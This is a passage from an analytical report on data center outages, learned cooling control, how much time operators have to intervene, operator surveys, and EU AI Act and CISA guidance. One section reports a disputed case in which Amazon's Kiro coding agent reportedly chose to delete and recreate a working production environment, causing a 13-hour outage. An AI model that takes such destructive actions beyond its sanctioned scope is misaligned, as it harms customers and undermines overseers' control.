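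The table classifies the main incidents by cause. "Rule-based" means that people wrote the logic in advance, as the companies' descriptions imply.

| Incident | What went wrong first | Type of cause |
|---|---|---|
| Google, several US regions, June 2019 | Maintenance software stopped network controllers in several locations | Rule-based software and human configuration errors |
| Amazon, Tokyo, August 2019 | A bug froze the cooling control system | Rule-based software |
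| Google, London, July 2022 | Cooling systems failed in extreme heat | Equipment; a human error then spread the effects |
| Microsoft, Sydney, August 2023 | Chillers stopped after a voltage dip and did not restart | Equipment and rule-based software |
| Amazon, Virginia, October 2025 | An old network plan overwrote a newer one | Rule-based software |
| Amazon, cost-management tool, December 2025 | An AI coding agent reportedly deleted a working system | Disputed: AI agent or human error |
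| Google, Netherlands, July 2026 | A voltage dip knocked out a chiller controller | Equipment and conventional controls |
| Microsoft, 33 regions, September 2026 | Paused updates resumed in bulk | Rule-based software |

Cooling failures are rare but can seriously disrupt services that depend on the data center. In November 2025, a failure at a CyrusOne site near Chicago stopped trading at the exchange operator CME Group for more than 10 hours, according to Data Center Frontier's *2025 Data Center Failures*. When a power dip took every cooling unit offline at a Microsoft site in the Netherlands, the national rail operator reported delays, according to W.Media's *‘Thermal Event’ at Microsoft Azure data center causes an outage*. Futurism's *Heat Death* reports that during an outage in northern Virginia in May 2026, Amazon had to bring in more cooling capacity before it could restart the affected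 hardware.

### Google's London site in the 2022 heat

On July 19, 2022, several redundant cooling systems failed at the same time in one of Google's London data centers. Google Cloud's *Multiple Cloud products experiencing elevated error rates, latencies or service unavailability* (2022) attributes the overheating to this failure and extraordinarily high outdoor temperatures. Google did not publish the indoor temperatures, explain why the systems failed together, or identify the software that controlled them. It had been using learned cooling control at some data centers since at least 2018, but the report does not establish whether a learned controller was involved in this failure.

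Engineers started work on the problem 29 minutes after the first alert. About an hour later, Google shut down 42 percent of its preemptible virtual machines in the London region. Customers rent these machines knowing that Google may stop them. Shutting them down reduced the heat and made room for workloads moving from the affected building. Three and a half hours after the alert, engineers decided to power down the whole data center. They repaired the cooling about four hours later, but it took another 14 hours to restore most services.

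A mistake by Google staff made the outage worse. Cloud companies divide a region into zones, groups of data centers kept separate so that one failure does not affect them all. Staff meant to route internal traffic away from the overheated zone but routed it away from all three London zones, and took about six hours to correct this. Meanwhile, customers could not read some of their files, even though the storage services keep copies in more than one zone.

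Some automatic protection failed too. Customers can pay for a database that switches to another zone if its own zone goes down, but 31 percent of such databases with their main copy in the affected zone failed to switch.

A learned controller would have had few such days to learn from, and its conventional fallback rules would not have helped much either, because the equipment itself had failed. Google proposed finding better ways to reduce the computing load in an overheating hall gradually, so that a full shutdown is less likely.

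### Chillers that did not restart

On August 30, 2023, lightning struck electrical equipment 18 miles (29 kilometers) from a Microsoft site in Sydney, and the voltage dipped. Chillers stopped in several data centers. Some restarted on their own, but 13 did not, according to the trade publication DCD. Staff had to climb to the roofs and restart those one at a time, moving from one data center to the next.

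By the time they reached the last five chillers, the water in the pipes was so hot that the machines' built-in protection blocked a restart. The two halls that depended on these five had seven chillers, including two spares, and needed at least four working. With five down, they had at most two.

Brent Ozar's *Why Australian Azure SQL DBs Went Down for 8+ Hours* (2023) gives a minute-by-minute timeline. Monitoring alerted the storage and database teams 1 hour and 49 minutes after the dip. Some equipment shut down automatically as the halls warmed, and after 2 hours and 53 minutes staff decided to shut down the rest. With less heat entering the water, the chillers were running again 38 minutes later. Microsoft took until September 3 to restore the last services, partly because the heat had damaged storage hardware. According to iTnews' *Microsoft had three staff at Australian data centre campus*,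 some customers' data was unavailable because every copy was offline.

Only three people on the night shift were available to restart chillers. Microsoft temporarily raised the number to seven but concluded that three would have been enough if they had started with the halls producing the most heat. Michael Hughes, who runs the company's data center operations in the Asia-Pacific region, said the software should have restarted the chillers automatically. Microsoft has since updated that software as its long-term response.

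A similar failure hit a data center that Google uses in the Netherlands in July 2026. According to Google Cloud (2026), the voltage dropped for only 3 milliseconds, but the chiller controller went offline and did not signal the water pumps to restart. The chillers still had power but shut down because no water was flowing. The backup cooling was unavailable because of construction work.

Six storage clusters shut themselves down 68 minutes after the fault, and the hall reached 44°C after about two hours. Staff restored the water flow by switching the pumps from automatic to manual. Cooling had fully recovered 4 hours and 41 minutes after the fault. A supplier's monitoring had flagged high temperatures within eight minutes, but according to Google's report, automated monitoring took 80 minutes to alert its engineers to the rising hall temperature. As a stopgap, the facility gave the chiller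 controllers their own battery supply.

Google does not give the hall's starting temperature. If it was 25°C, the air warmed by an average of about 0.15°C a minute, and starting 3°C warmer would have given staff about 20 minutes less to respond. A controller that saves energy by running a hall warmer therefore leaves staff less time to respond in an emergency, whether or not it uses machine learning.

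### One fault that disabled both backups

The cooling failure at an Amazon data center in Tokyo on August 23, 2019, is the most relevant one for a learned controller because the fault was in the supervisory software. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon EC2 and Amazon EBS Service Event* (2019), the control system ran on several computers so that it could keep working if one failed. While the system was moving work away from one of them, a bug made it exchange far too many messages with the cooling equipment, and the system stopped responding.

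Amazon had two protections against this. If the control system failed, the cooling equipment was supposed to run at full power until the system recovered. Operators could also bypass the control system and put the cooling into a "purge" mode that quickly blows out hot air. The first protection worked in most of the building, but in a small part the cooling shut down. Staff then tried the purge mode there, which also failed.

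Both protections depended on the same programmable logic controllers, the small industrial computers that run the air handlers, and some of these had also stopped responding. Staff could see little of what the cooling equipment was doing because they monitored it through the failed control system. They had to inspect and reset each affected piece of equipment by hand, and cooling returned 2 hours and 45 minutes after the first servers shut down.

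Google lists backup rules and human override as separate protections among the eight safety mechanisms for its learned controller. They are separate only if they share no component that can fail. Amazon began changing the Tokyo air handlers so that the purge mode would bypass the logic controllers entirely, as it already did in the company's newest designs, and trained local staff to recognize and fix the fault.

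### How long a person has to intervene

According to Gamble and Gao, Google's operators can exit AI control at any time. That helps only if something else can cool the servers and someone acts soon enough. In the London, Sydney and Dutch halls, staff had one to three hours before large-scale shutdowns but failed to restore cooling in time.

Racks of AI processors leave much less time. Akram, in *AI Workloads Compressing Data Center Failure Timelines*, reports that the power of a rack has risen from about 20 kilowatts to more than 100. A simple estimate of the time until a liquid-cooled rack gets too hot is

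time = coolant mass × heat capacity × permitted temperature rise ÷ power

Suppose the pipes and metal plates in a 100-kilowatt rack hold 50 kilograms of coolant, which absorbs 3.5 kilojoules per kilogram for each degree Celsius it warms. If the flow stops, the coolant warms by 20°C in 35 seconds. In a 20-kilowatt rack with the same amount of coolant, this would take almost three minutes. The metal in the rack slows the warming by absorbing some of the heat, but the chips warm faster than the coolant does on average because stationary coolant carries little heat away from them.

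If the chillers fail but the pumps keep running, the heat spreads through all the coolant in the loop. The same 20°C rise would then take much longer, nearly 12 minutes with 1,000 kilograms of coolant per rack. Backup power for the pumps therefore adds more time than a faster operator could save.

Published measurements from real failures are scarce. AI CERTs' *West Texas Outage Highlights AI Operational Risk* describes a liquid-cooled AI site in Abilene, Texas, where the chillers froze when the outdoor temperature fell to 12°F (-11°C). Coolant stopped circulating, and the racks overheated "within minutes." AI CERTs is a certification company, not the site's operator, and doesn't give an exact time or temperature for the overheating, but its account is consistent with the estimate.

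Google's engineers in London took 29 minutes to start work on the problem. At a liquid-cooled site where the flow has stopped, a human override would come too late to protect the running servers. An automatic system has to cut the load or restart the flow, acting on rules that an operator approved earlier, as NVIDIA's leak response does. People can still decide when to restart the equipment.

Even with plenty of time, staff may be unable to reach the equipment. When air circulation failed at an Amazon data center in Frankfurt, a fire suppression system went off and removed oxygen from the air. According to DCD, staff could not enter the hall for about an hour, which made the outage longer. AWS's list of public summaries does not include this outage.

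### A maintenance command that crossed locations

Cooling failures usually stay within one building, but automation failures can spread further. On June 2, 2019, Google's maintenance software disrupted much of the company's network in the Americas within minutes. Google's cluster management software, such as Borg, helps automate maintenance (Google Cloud, 2019). Before work starts on a power supply, for example, it moves jobs off the affected machines or pauses them until the work is done.

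Three faults combined to cause the incident. Google had configured the jobs that control its network to stop during maintenance, and had marked the clusters running those jobs as eligible for a rare type of maintenance event. The maintenance software also had a bug that let it stop several independent clusters at once, even in different places.

The event began at one location at 11:45 a.m. Pacific time. The software listed the clusters to stop there, but those clusters also ran network control jobs for other locations, and the software stopped all of those jobs. No check rejected a request that affected locations other than the one under maintenance.

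Google had designed the network to run for a while without its controllers, and it did so for several minutes. Then routes between some locations disappeared, and the remaining connections became congested. Customers' machines in four cloud regions were unreachable, while regions in Europe and Asia did not have this congestion.

Monitoring alerted engineers within two minutes, but their tools relied on the same congested network. Some engineers had to travel to secure facilities. They found the cause and halted the maintenance software after 76 minutes. The network did not recover immediately, because stopping every copy of the controllers in a location had erased their configuration, which Google had to rebuild and redistribute. Full service returned 4 hours and 25 minutes after the incident began.

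An override can stop a harmful program but does not undo its effects. Google planned to have the controllers save their configuration, which it expected to make recovery about ten times as fast. It also planned to let the network run longer without controllers, and to make the cluster management software reject any request to stop jobs in several locations at once, regardless of the sender. This last constraint would work equally well against a bad command from a learned scheduler.

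### A safety check that went out of date

Amazon's outage of October 2025 started with a system that maintains addresses for DynamoDB, a database on which many other Amazon services depend. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes two components of this system. A planner regularly produces a new plan listing the machines that should receive traffic. Three independent programs, called enactors, apply the latest plan to the public address records. The enactors run in separate zones so that updates continue if one fails.

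An enactor checks that its plan is newer than the last one applied, but only once, before it starts. An invented numbering shows how this failed:

1. The first enactor picks up plan 100, confirms that it is the newest, and then runs into unusual delays.
2. The second enactor picks up plan 140 and applies it everywhere.
3. The first enactor finally reaches DynamoDB's main address and replaces plan 140 with plan 100. Its check is out of date, so nothing stops it.
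4. The second enactor cleans up old plans and deletes plan 100, which is now in use. The main address points to no machines at all.

The deletion also left the records in a state that no enactor could repair, so people had to fix them. An expiry time on each plan, like the one SOL puts on every prediction, could have prevented the third step.

Engineers found the cause in 50 minutes and restored the addresses after 2 hours and 37 minutes, but customers could not start new virtual machines normally for 14 hours. The system that manages Amazon's physical servers had lost track of them during the outage. When it tried to reconnect to all of them at once, each attempt timed out, and the retries added to the queue. Amazon had no established procedure for this, and engineers experimented for almost two hours before they limited incoming work and restarted parts of the system.

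Most of the damage stayed in the Virginia region because Amazon runs its regions separately, but some services elsewhere depended on Virginia. For about an hour and a half, some Redshift database customers could not run queries in any region because Redshift looked up user groups there. Amazon disabled the planner and the enactors worldwide until it could fix them.

### When gradual rollout does not help

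Operators often introduce software in stages, as Google does with Autopilot, so that a fault appears in a few places first. This works best for faults that show up soon after installation. Google's 2019 bug appeared only during a rare maintenance event, and Amazon's 2025 bug only with unlikely timing, so both could have passed through a staged rollout unnoticed. A rollout can also miss a fault in a learned controller if the conditions that trigger it do not occur during that period.

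Updates meant to roll out in stages can also happen too close together. Microsoft had paused updates to a group of network gateways, the machines that connect customers' own networks to its cloud. When the pause expired in September 2026, many updates resumed within a short time, according to Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026). The restarting gateways flooded the system that gives them their settings. An earlier change had already slowed that system.

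Microsoft updates paired gateways one after the other so that one always works. But its health check marked the first gateway as ready before it had its settings back, and the second then restarted too. Some customers lost their connection until the gateways timed out after about 30 minutes and returned to the last settings known to work. That fallback needed no human action or contact with the overloaded system. Gateway management failed intermittently across 33 regions over nearly six hours, until engineers reversed the earlier change, after first trying the reversal in one region.

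Health checks made other outages worse. During Amazon's October outage, an automatic check marked working load balancers as broken because their newly started neighbors were not yet connected, and it removed capacity that customers needed. Engineers fixed this by turning off automatic failover. At a Microsoft site in Sweden in September 2026, overloaded servers failed a health check because they could not reach their database. The check restarted them, which left fewer servers to handle the load.

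Automatic failover in a cooling plant could trigger unnecessarily in the same way if it reacted to a faulty sensor or a lost connection. Amazon responded by limiting how much capacity a single load balancer may remove when checks fail. A data center could similarly limit how many halls may switch controllers at once.

### Amazon's coding agent

The incident that comes closest to a failure caused by giving AI authority to act involved a coding agent rather than a learned controller. In mid-December 2025, AWS engineers let the company's agent, Kiro, change a system used by customers, and the system was down for 13 hours. The Decoder summarizes this account from the Financial Times, which cited four people familiar with the matter. They said Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment." Employees also described a second incident involving another Amazon AI tool.

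Amazon confirmed to Reuters that it had lost a cost-management feature in December, but denied that AI was the cause. In its published reply, Amazon attributed the interruption to user error: a badly configured role that gave too much access. It said the event affected one service in one of its 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries, and it called the claim of a second AWS event "entirely false." According to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, the company considered the involvement of AI tools a coincidence.

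The two accounts differ more about blame than about events. The Financial Times article, *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, quotes Amazon as saying that Kiro asks for authorization by default but the engineer had "broader permissions than expected." Employees told the newspaper that AI tools received the same permissions as the person using them, and that the engineers had not needed the second person's approval that is normally required. Amazon's published reply does not address whether Kiro deleted anything.

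If Kiro chose to delete a working system, its decision was at fault as well as its permissions, which only determined what it could do. Amazon is right, though, that a person with the same access could have caused the same damage. Amazon's internal review might settle the question, but the company has not published it, and the event was too small to require a public summary. The incident became widely known because employees talked to a newspaper, and a similar one involving a cooling or scheduling controller could easily stay private. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to its production systems.

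## What operators will allow and what the law requires

Most data center operators would let AI analyze their sensor readings, but fewer than a third would let it control equipment, for example by changing setpoints. In the Uptime Institute's latest annual survey, conducted in April and May 2026, Donnellan and colleagues asked operators for which tasks, if any, they would let AI make operational decisions, assuming it had been adequately trained on historical data. Respondents could choose more than one task.

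| Task | 2025 (630 respondents) | 2026 (613 respondents) |
|---|---|---|
| Analyzing sensor data and alarms | 73% | 71% |
| Predictive maintenance | 70% | 65% |
| Writing operating procedures | 55% | 55% |
| Controlling equipment, such as setpoints | 35% | 31% |
| Staffing and shifts | 21% | 24% |
| Changing configurations | 14% | 16% |
| None of these | 6% | 9% |

The survey options did not include recommending a setting for a person to approve. Predictive maintenance comes closest, since a person usually still has to replace the pump after software forecasts its failure. Donnellan and colleagues describe the setpoint option as choosing values within predefined ranges, roughly the authority Meta's airflow policy has. The option printed with the results mentions only controlling equipment, so some respondents may have refused because they pictured wider powers. Donnellan and colleagues define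 configuration changes as automated changes to mechanical and electrical equipment.

### Trends and reasons

Trust fell for three of the six uses, stayed level for one and rose for two, so the figures from Donnellan and colleagues don't support their conclusion that it fell for most. Chance alone could move a share of about a third by up to 5 points between two random samples of this size, so the drop from 35 to 31 percent for equipment control is weak evidence of a change in attitudes. The 2024 survey can't be used to extend the trend because, according to FOSS Force (2024), it used a single yes-or-no question about trusting a trained AI with operational decisions in general.

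The published results don't include the respondents' own reasons for caution. Uptime thinks that operators are reacting to reports of mistakes by AI systems in other businesses, and that many judge AI by consumer chatbots. The question did not specify a type of AI, so some respondents may have had a language model in mind and others a controller like Google's. Few operators have tried AI built for data centers, and those that have tend to keep the results private for competitive reasons.

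Operators' expectations fit the published evidence fairly well. About half see higher efficiency (52 percent) or staff productivity (51 percent) as a benefit of AI, but most do not expect fewer outages. The share expecting fewer human errors fell by 11 points in a year, to 40 percent, which is too large a drop to be explained by chance.

Their confidence in their own data is harder to justify. On average, more than 90 percent were very or mostly confident in the quality of readings from their sensors, software and equipment. But Google found gas meters that reported inconsistently, and the BCOOLER team found thermometers that disagreed. Operators who have never compared their instruments' readings have little reason to doubt them.

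Vendors expect AI to play a larger role. Uptime Institute (2026) asked 341 vendors, many of which sell AI products themselves, how their clients would be using AI a year later. The most common answer, from 37 percent, was that clients would rely on AI together with human intervention for all or most operational decisions. About a quarter expected clients to stay cautious and use AI for a few low-risk decisions at most.

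### Whom the survey represents

The 2026 survey received responses from 801 owners and operators, though not all answered every question. Just over half were in North America and Europe, and nearly a quarter worked for companies that provide data center or computing services to others. Each respondent counts once, whether their company runs one small server hall or hundreds of large sites.

The survey counts each operator equally, but a few companies run much of the world's capacity. Suppose an industry has 100 operators, of which 99 run 1 megawatt each and one runs 900. If 31 of them would let AI choose setpoints, the survey result would be 31 percent. But AI could be choosing setpoints for 93 percent of capacity if the largest operator is among the 31, and for only 3 percent if it isn't. Size also makes a difference to the survey's PUE results, which average 1.52 overall but 1.45 for respondents'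 largest data centers.

The regional results show the same gap between the typical operator and the largest ones. In the previous year's survey, Uptime Institute (2025) found that North American operators trusted AI the least. Yet Google and Meta, which have published the most about learned control of their own cooling, are both American.

### The EU's test for critical infrastructure

The European Union's AI Act places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. These include safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure. Recital 55, in the Act's explanatory preamble, gives the example of a system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing center.

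McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's briefing, sets out three conditions, all of which a system must meet:

- Its intended use is as a safety component.
- That use concerns the management and operation of critical infrastructure. Cloud computing and data center services are both on the EU's list.
- The company using it is a "critical entity," which means that a member state has designated it under a separate law, the Critical Entities Resilience Directive.

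Under the third condition, the same software could be high-risk in one data center but not covered by this part of the Act in another.

The first condition is the most difficult. The Act's definition, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers a component that performs a safety function or one whose failure or malfunction endangers people's health and safety or property. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the second part of the definition can cover systems not designed for safety.

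In July 2026 the EU narrowed the definition through the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that amends the Act. According to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*, the definition now excludes systems that only assist users, automate processes or optimize performance, unless their failure could endanger people or property. A European Parliament summary includes the same condition, so an energy-saving purpose is not enough by itself to exclude a system from the definition.

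The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI systems* (2026), published in May before the amendment, gives more detailed advice. The target for a final version is the end of 2026, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026). The final version will not be binding either. The general part of the draft, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), acknowledges that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

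### Is a cooling controller a safety component?

Under the European Commission's draft, a safety component must directly protect the infrastructure against physical harm to people or damage to property, and AI that only improves efficiency or cost would not qualify. An energy-saving controller looks like that kind of optimization system. At Google, the local control system and the backup rules provide the protection. The Commission also wants assessors to consider whether a backup system could prevent the damage. When a data hall overheats, the usual result is a service interruption, which the Commission distinguishes from physical harm.

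The opposing argument is based on the harm a controller could do by failing. During the Sydney outage, heat damaged storage hardware. If a learned controller could overheat a hall in the same way, its malfunction would endanger property, whatever its purpose. The draft also lists six safety functions, including controlling the infrastructure's behavior to limit possible damage, which a controller arguably does when it sends colder water to a warming hall.

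The Commission's road traffic examples suggest that classification depends on whether a system can make changes directly. It classes a system that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights as high-risk, but not one that analyzes traffic flow without directly triggering any changes. By that reasoning, Google's 2016 software would not be high-risk because it recommended settings to operators, but its 2018 successor might be, since it sends commands to the plant.

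Under the draft, whether a controller counts as a safety component probably depends largely on how well the plant is protected without it. Meta's policy chooses one airflow setpoint while other controls hold temperature and humidity within fixed limits, so it would be hard to call a safety component. Zhan and colleagues' controller commanded the cooling units directly, with no described check on its commands, so it would be much more likely to count as one, at least if a designated company in the EU ran it.

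This approach gives operators a reason to build a good fallback, but assessors would have to check that the fallback is independent, unlike the two protections that failed together at Amazon's Tokyo data center. A learned system that decided when to shut down an overheating hall would be a clearer case than any of these controllers, because its purpose would be to protect equipment.

The draft is less consistent about predictive maintenance, which 65 percent of operators in Uptime's survey would allow. The Commission's list of safety functions includes detecting worn parts that may need replacement, but its examples exclude maintenance tools for roads and gas pipelines, partly because other safeguards remain in place. The Commission notes that a bridge can operate without its monitoring system and treats that system as an additional safety component. Yet it excludes the road maintenance tool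 partly because the road system can function without it. A company that uses AI to predict chiller failures could find support in the draft for treating its tool as a safety component or for excluding it.

### Schedulers and power limits

The case for leaving schedulers out of the category is stronger. The European Commission lists systems that predict or optimize the load on a network among those without a direct safety function. Forecasts of how long a virtual machine will run, or when it will be busy, serve a similar purpose. If Google's Autopilot sets a memory limit too low, a program crashes, but no equipment breaks.

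The answer could change if an operator relied on a learned power limit to keep electrical equipment from overloading, because the software would then be protecting property, even if it also decided which jobs could run. Google's daily carbon limits don't appear to protect property in this way, because a bad forecast mainly delays work that can wait.

AlphaEvolve's scoring rule may not count as an AI system at all. An AI wrote it, but the rule running in Borg is a fixed formula with four inputs. A company could therefore use AI to redesign its scheduler without running anything that the high-risk rules cover.

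Systems that cut a data center's power use to help the grid might fall under a different legal category, because the EU's list of essential electricity services includes demand response. For that category to apply, the software would still need a safety function, and a member state would have to designate the company as a critical electricity entity. Google's published demand-response contracts are in the United States.

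### Duties and dates

If a controller is high-risk under the EU AI Act, the obligations include risk management, data governance, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, cybersecurity and monitoring after release, according to Baker McKenzie's *European Commission publishes draft guidance on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. Article 12 also requires the system to record events automatically.

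For a cooling controller, risk management would have to cover failures such as a thermometer that reads too low. Logging would be technically easy, and operators could use the logs to count how often the plant returned to conventional control, a figure that neither Google nor Meta has published. Human oversight would probably resemble Google's arrangement, in which operators can watch the controller and switch it off, since they could hardly approve each command.

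These duties will apply from December 2, 2027, to stand-alone systems in the Act's listed categories, including critical infrastructure, and from August 2, 2028, to AI built into products covered by EU safety law. The Digital Omnibus postponed the date for the listed categories from August 2, 2026.

McCann FitzGerald explains that the Act does not cover a high-risk system already in use before December 2, 2027, unless its design changes significantly. A private company that installs a controller in November 2027 could therefore run it for years without meeting the new duties. Public authorities have until August 2, 2030, to make their existing systems comply.

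This exemption is hard to apply to learned systems because many of them keep changing. Google retrains its model of virtual machine lifetimes about once a month, and some cooling controllers learn from each day's operation. Retraining on new data with the same inputs and limits looks like routine upkeep. Letting a controller switch chillers on and off when it could previously only adjust their temperature looks more like a design change. Between those two cases, a company might widen a controller's operating range a little each year without any single change seeming significant.

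### Advice from security agencies

The most detailed official advice on AI in industrial control is voluntary. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies from the United States and six allied countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* on December 3, 2025. Operational technology means systems that monitor or control physical equipment. The agencies' definition includes building management systems, so the advice applies to data center cooling.

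The agencies advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment when there is no human in the loop, warning that problems can escalate before anyone notices. Where AI does change the control logic, they suggest using safety thresholds or readings from alternative sensors to determine when a person steps in. Their examples of AI at the supervisory level, where Google's cooling software operates, are mostly tools that detect faults or make recommendations.

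This advice is more cautious than current practice at Google and Meta. Google moved to direct control because carrying out recommendations required too much work from its operators. An operator could still follow much of the advice by letting the controller run freely within narrow limits and calling a person when a reading crosses a threshold. At a liquid-cooled site where a person would have no time to respond, the automatic protection would have to work alone.

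For that protection, the agencies recommend that operators:

- set thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control;
- add AI failures to their existing safety and incident plans, including how to bypass or replace the AI;
- log the AI's decisions under an identity separate from those of staff and other machines;
- test the system away from the live plant before trying it in production.

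A separate identity for the AI in the logs would have been useful in the dispute over Amazon's coding agent, where the AI tools reportedly had the same permissions as the engineers using them. The agencies write that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for operational technology.

The agencies also prefer designs in which the plant sends data out to the AI without giving it standing access to the control network. That works for a system that only analyzes data or makes recommendations. A cloud controller like the one Google described in 2018 needs a route back into the plant for its commands, and an attacker might use the same route. They suggest asking vendors whether their product can run on site, and insisting that the operator can switch off its AI features.

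Staff can take over from a failed controller only if they still know how to run the plant. The agencies warn that heavy reliance on AI may erode manual skills, and recommend training people to check its output against other evidence, including their own senses. Uptime Institute's *Preventing skill decay as AI use expands* (2026) raises a similar concern. The problem may get worse, because a shortage of staff makes automation more attractive and leaves fewer people who can restart a chiller by hand. In the 2026 survey, 53 percent of operators had trouble finding qualified candidates, up from 46 percent a year earlier.

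### What outsiders can find out

The public may not know when the EU's high-risk rules apply to a system. According to the European Commission, a company that a member state has designated as critical does not have to tell its AI supplier about the designation. It can instead require in its contract that the software meet the high-risk standard. Article 13 of the Act, which sets the transparency duty for high-risk systems, covers what the supplier must tell the company using the software.

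CISA and its partners likewise focus on what vendors tell operators. They recommend contracts that require vendors to explain which AI features a product contains and where the models run. Vendors should also warn operators if they discover that the AI can take inappropriate action. Under this guidance, operators may voluntarily report AI security incidents to the authorities.

Energy reporting covers results more than methods. According to Donnellan and colleagues, European operators are more likely than North American ones to collect environmental data for each site, largely because the EU's Energy Efficiency Directive requires reports. Three-quarters of operators report a site's power consumption or PUE to governments, customers or other outside parties. If a site's PUE falls from 1.40 to 1.35, a regulator cannot tell from that figure whether the operator installed a learned controller,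 bought a better chiller or had a cool summer.
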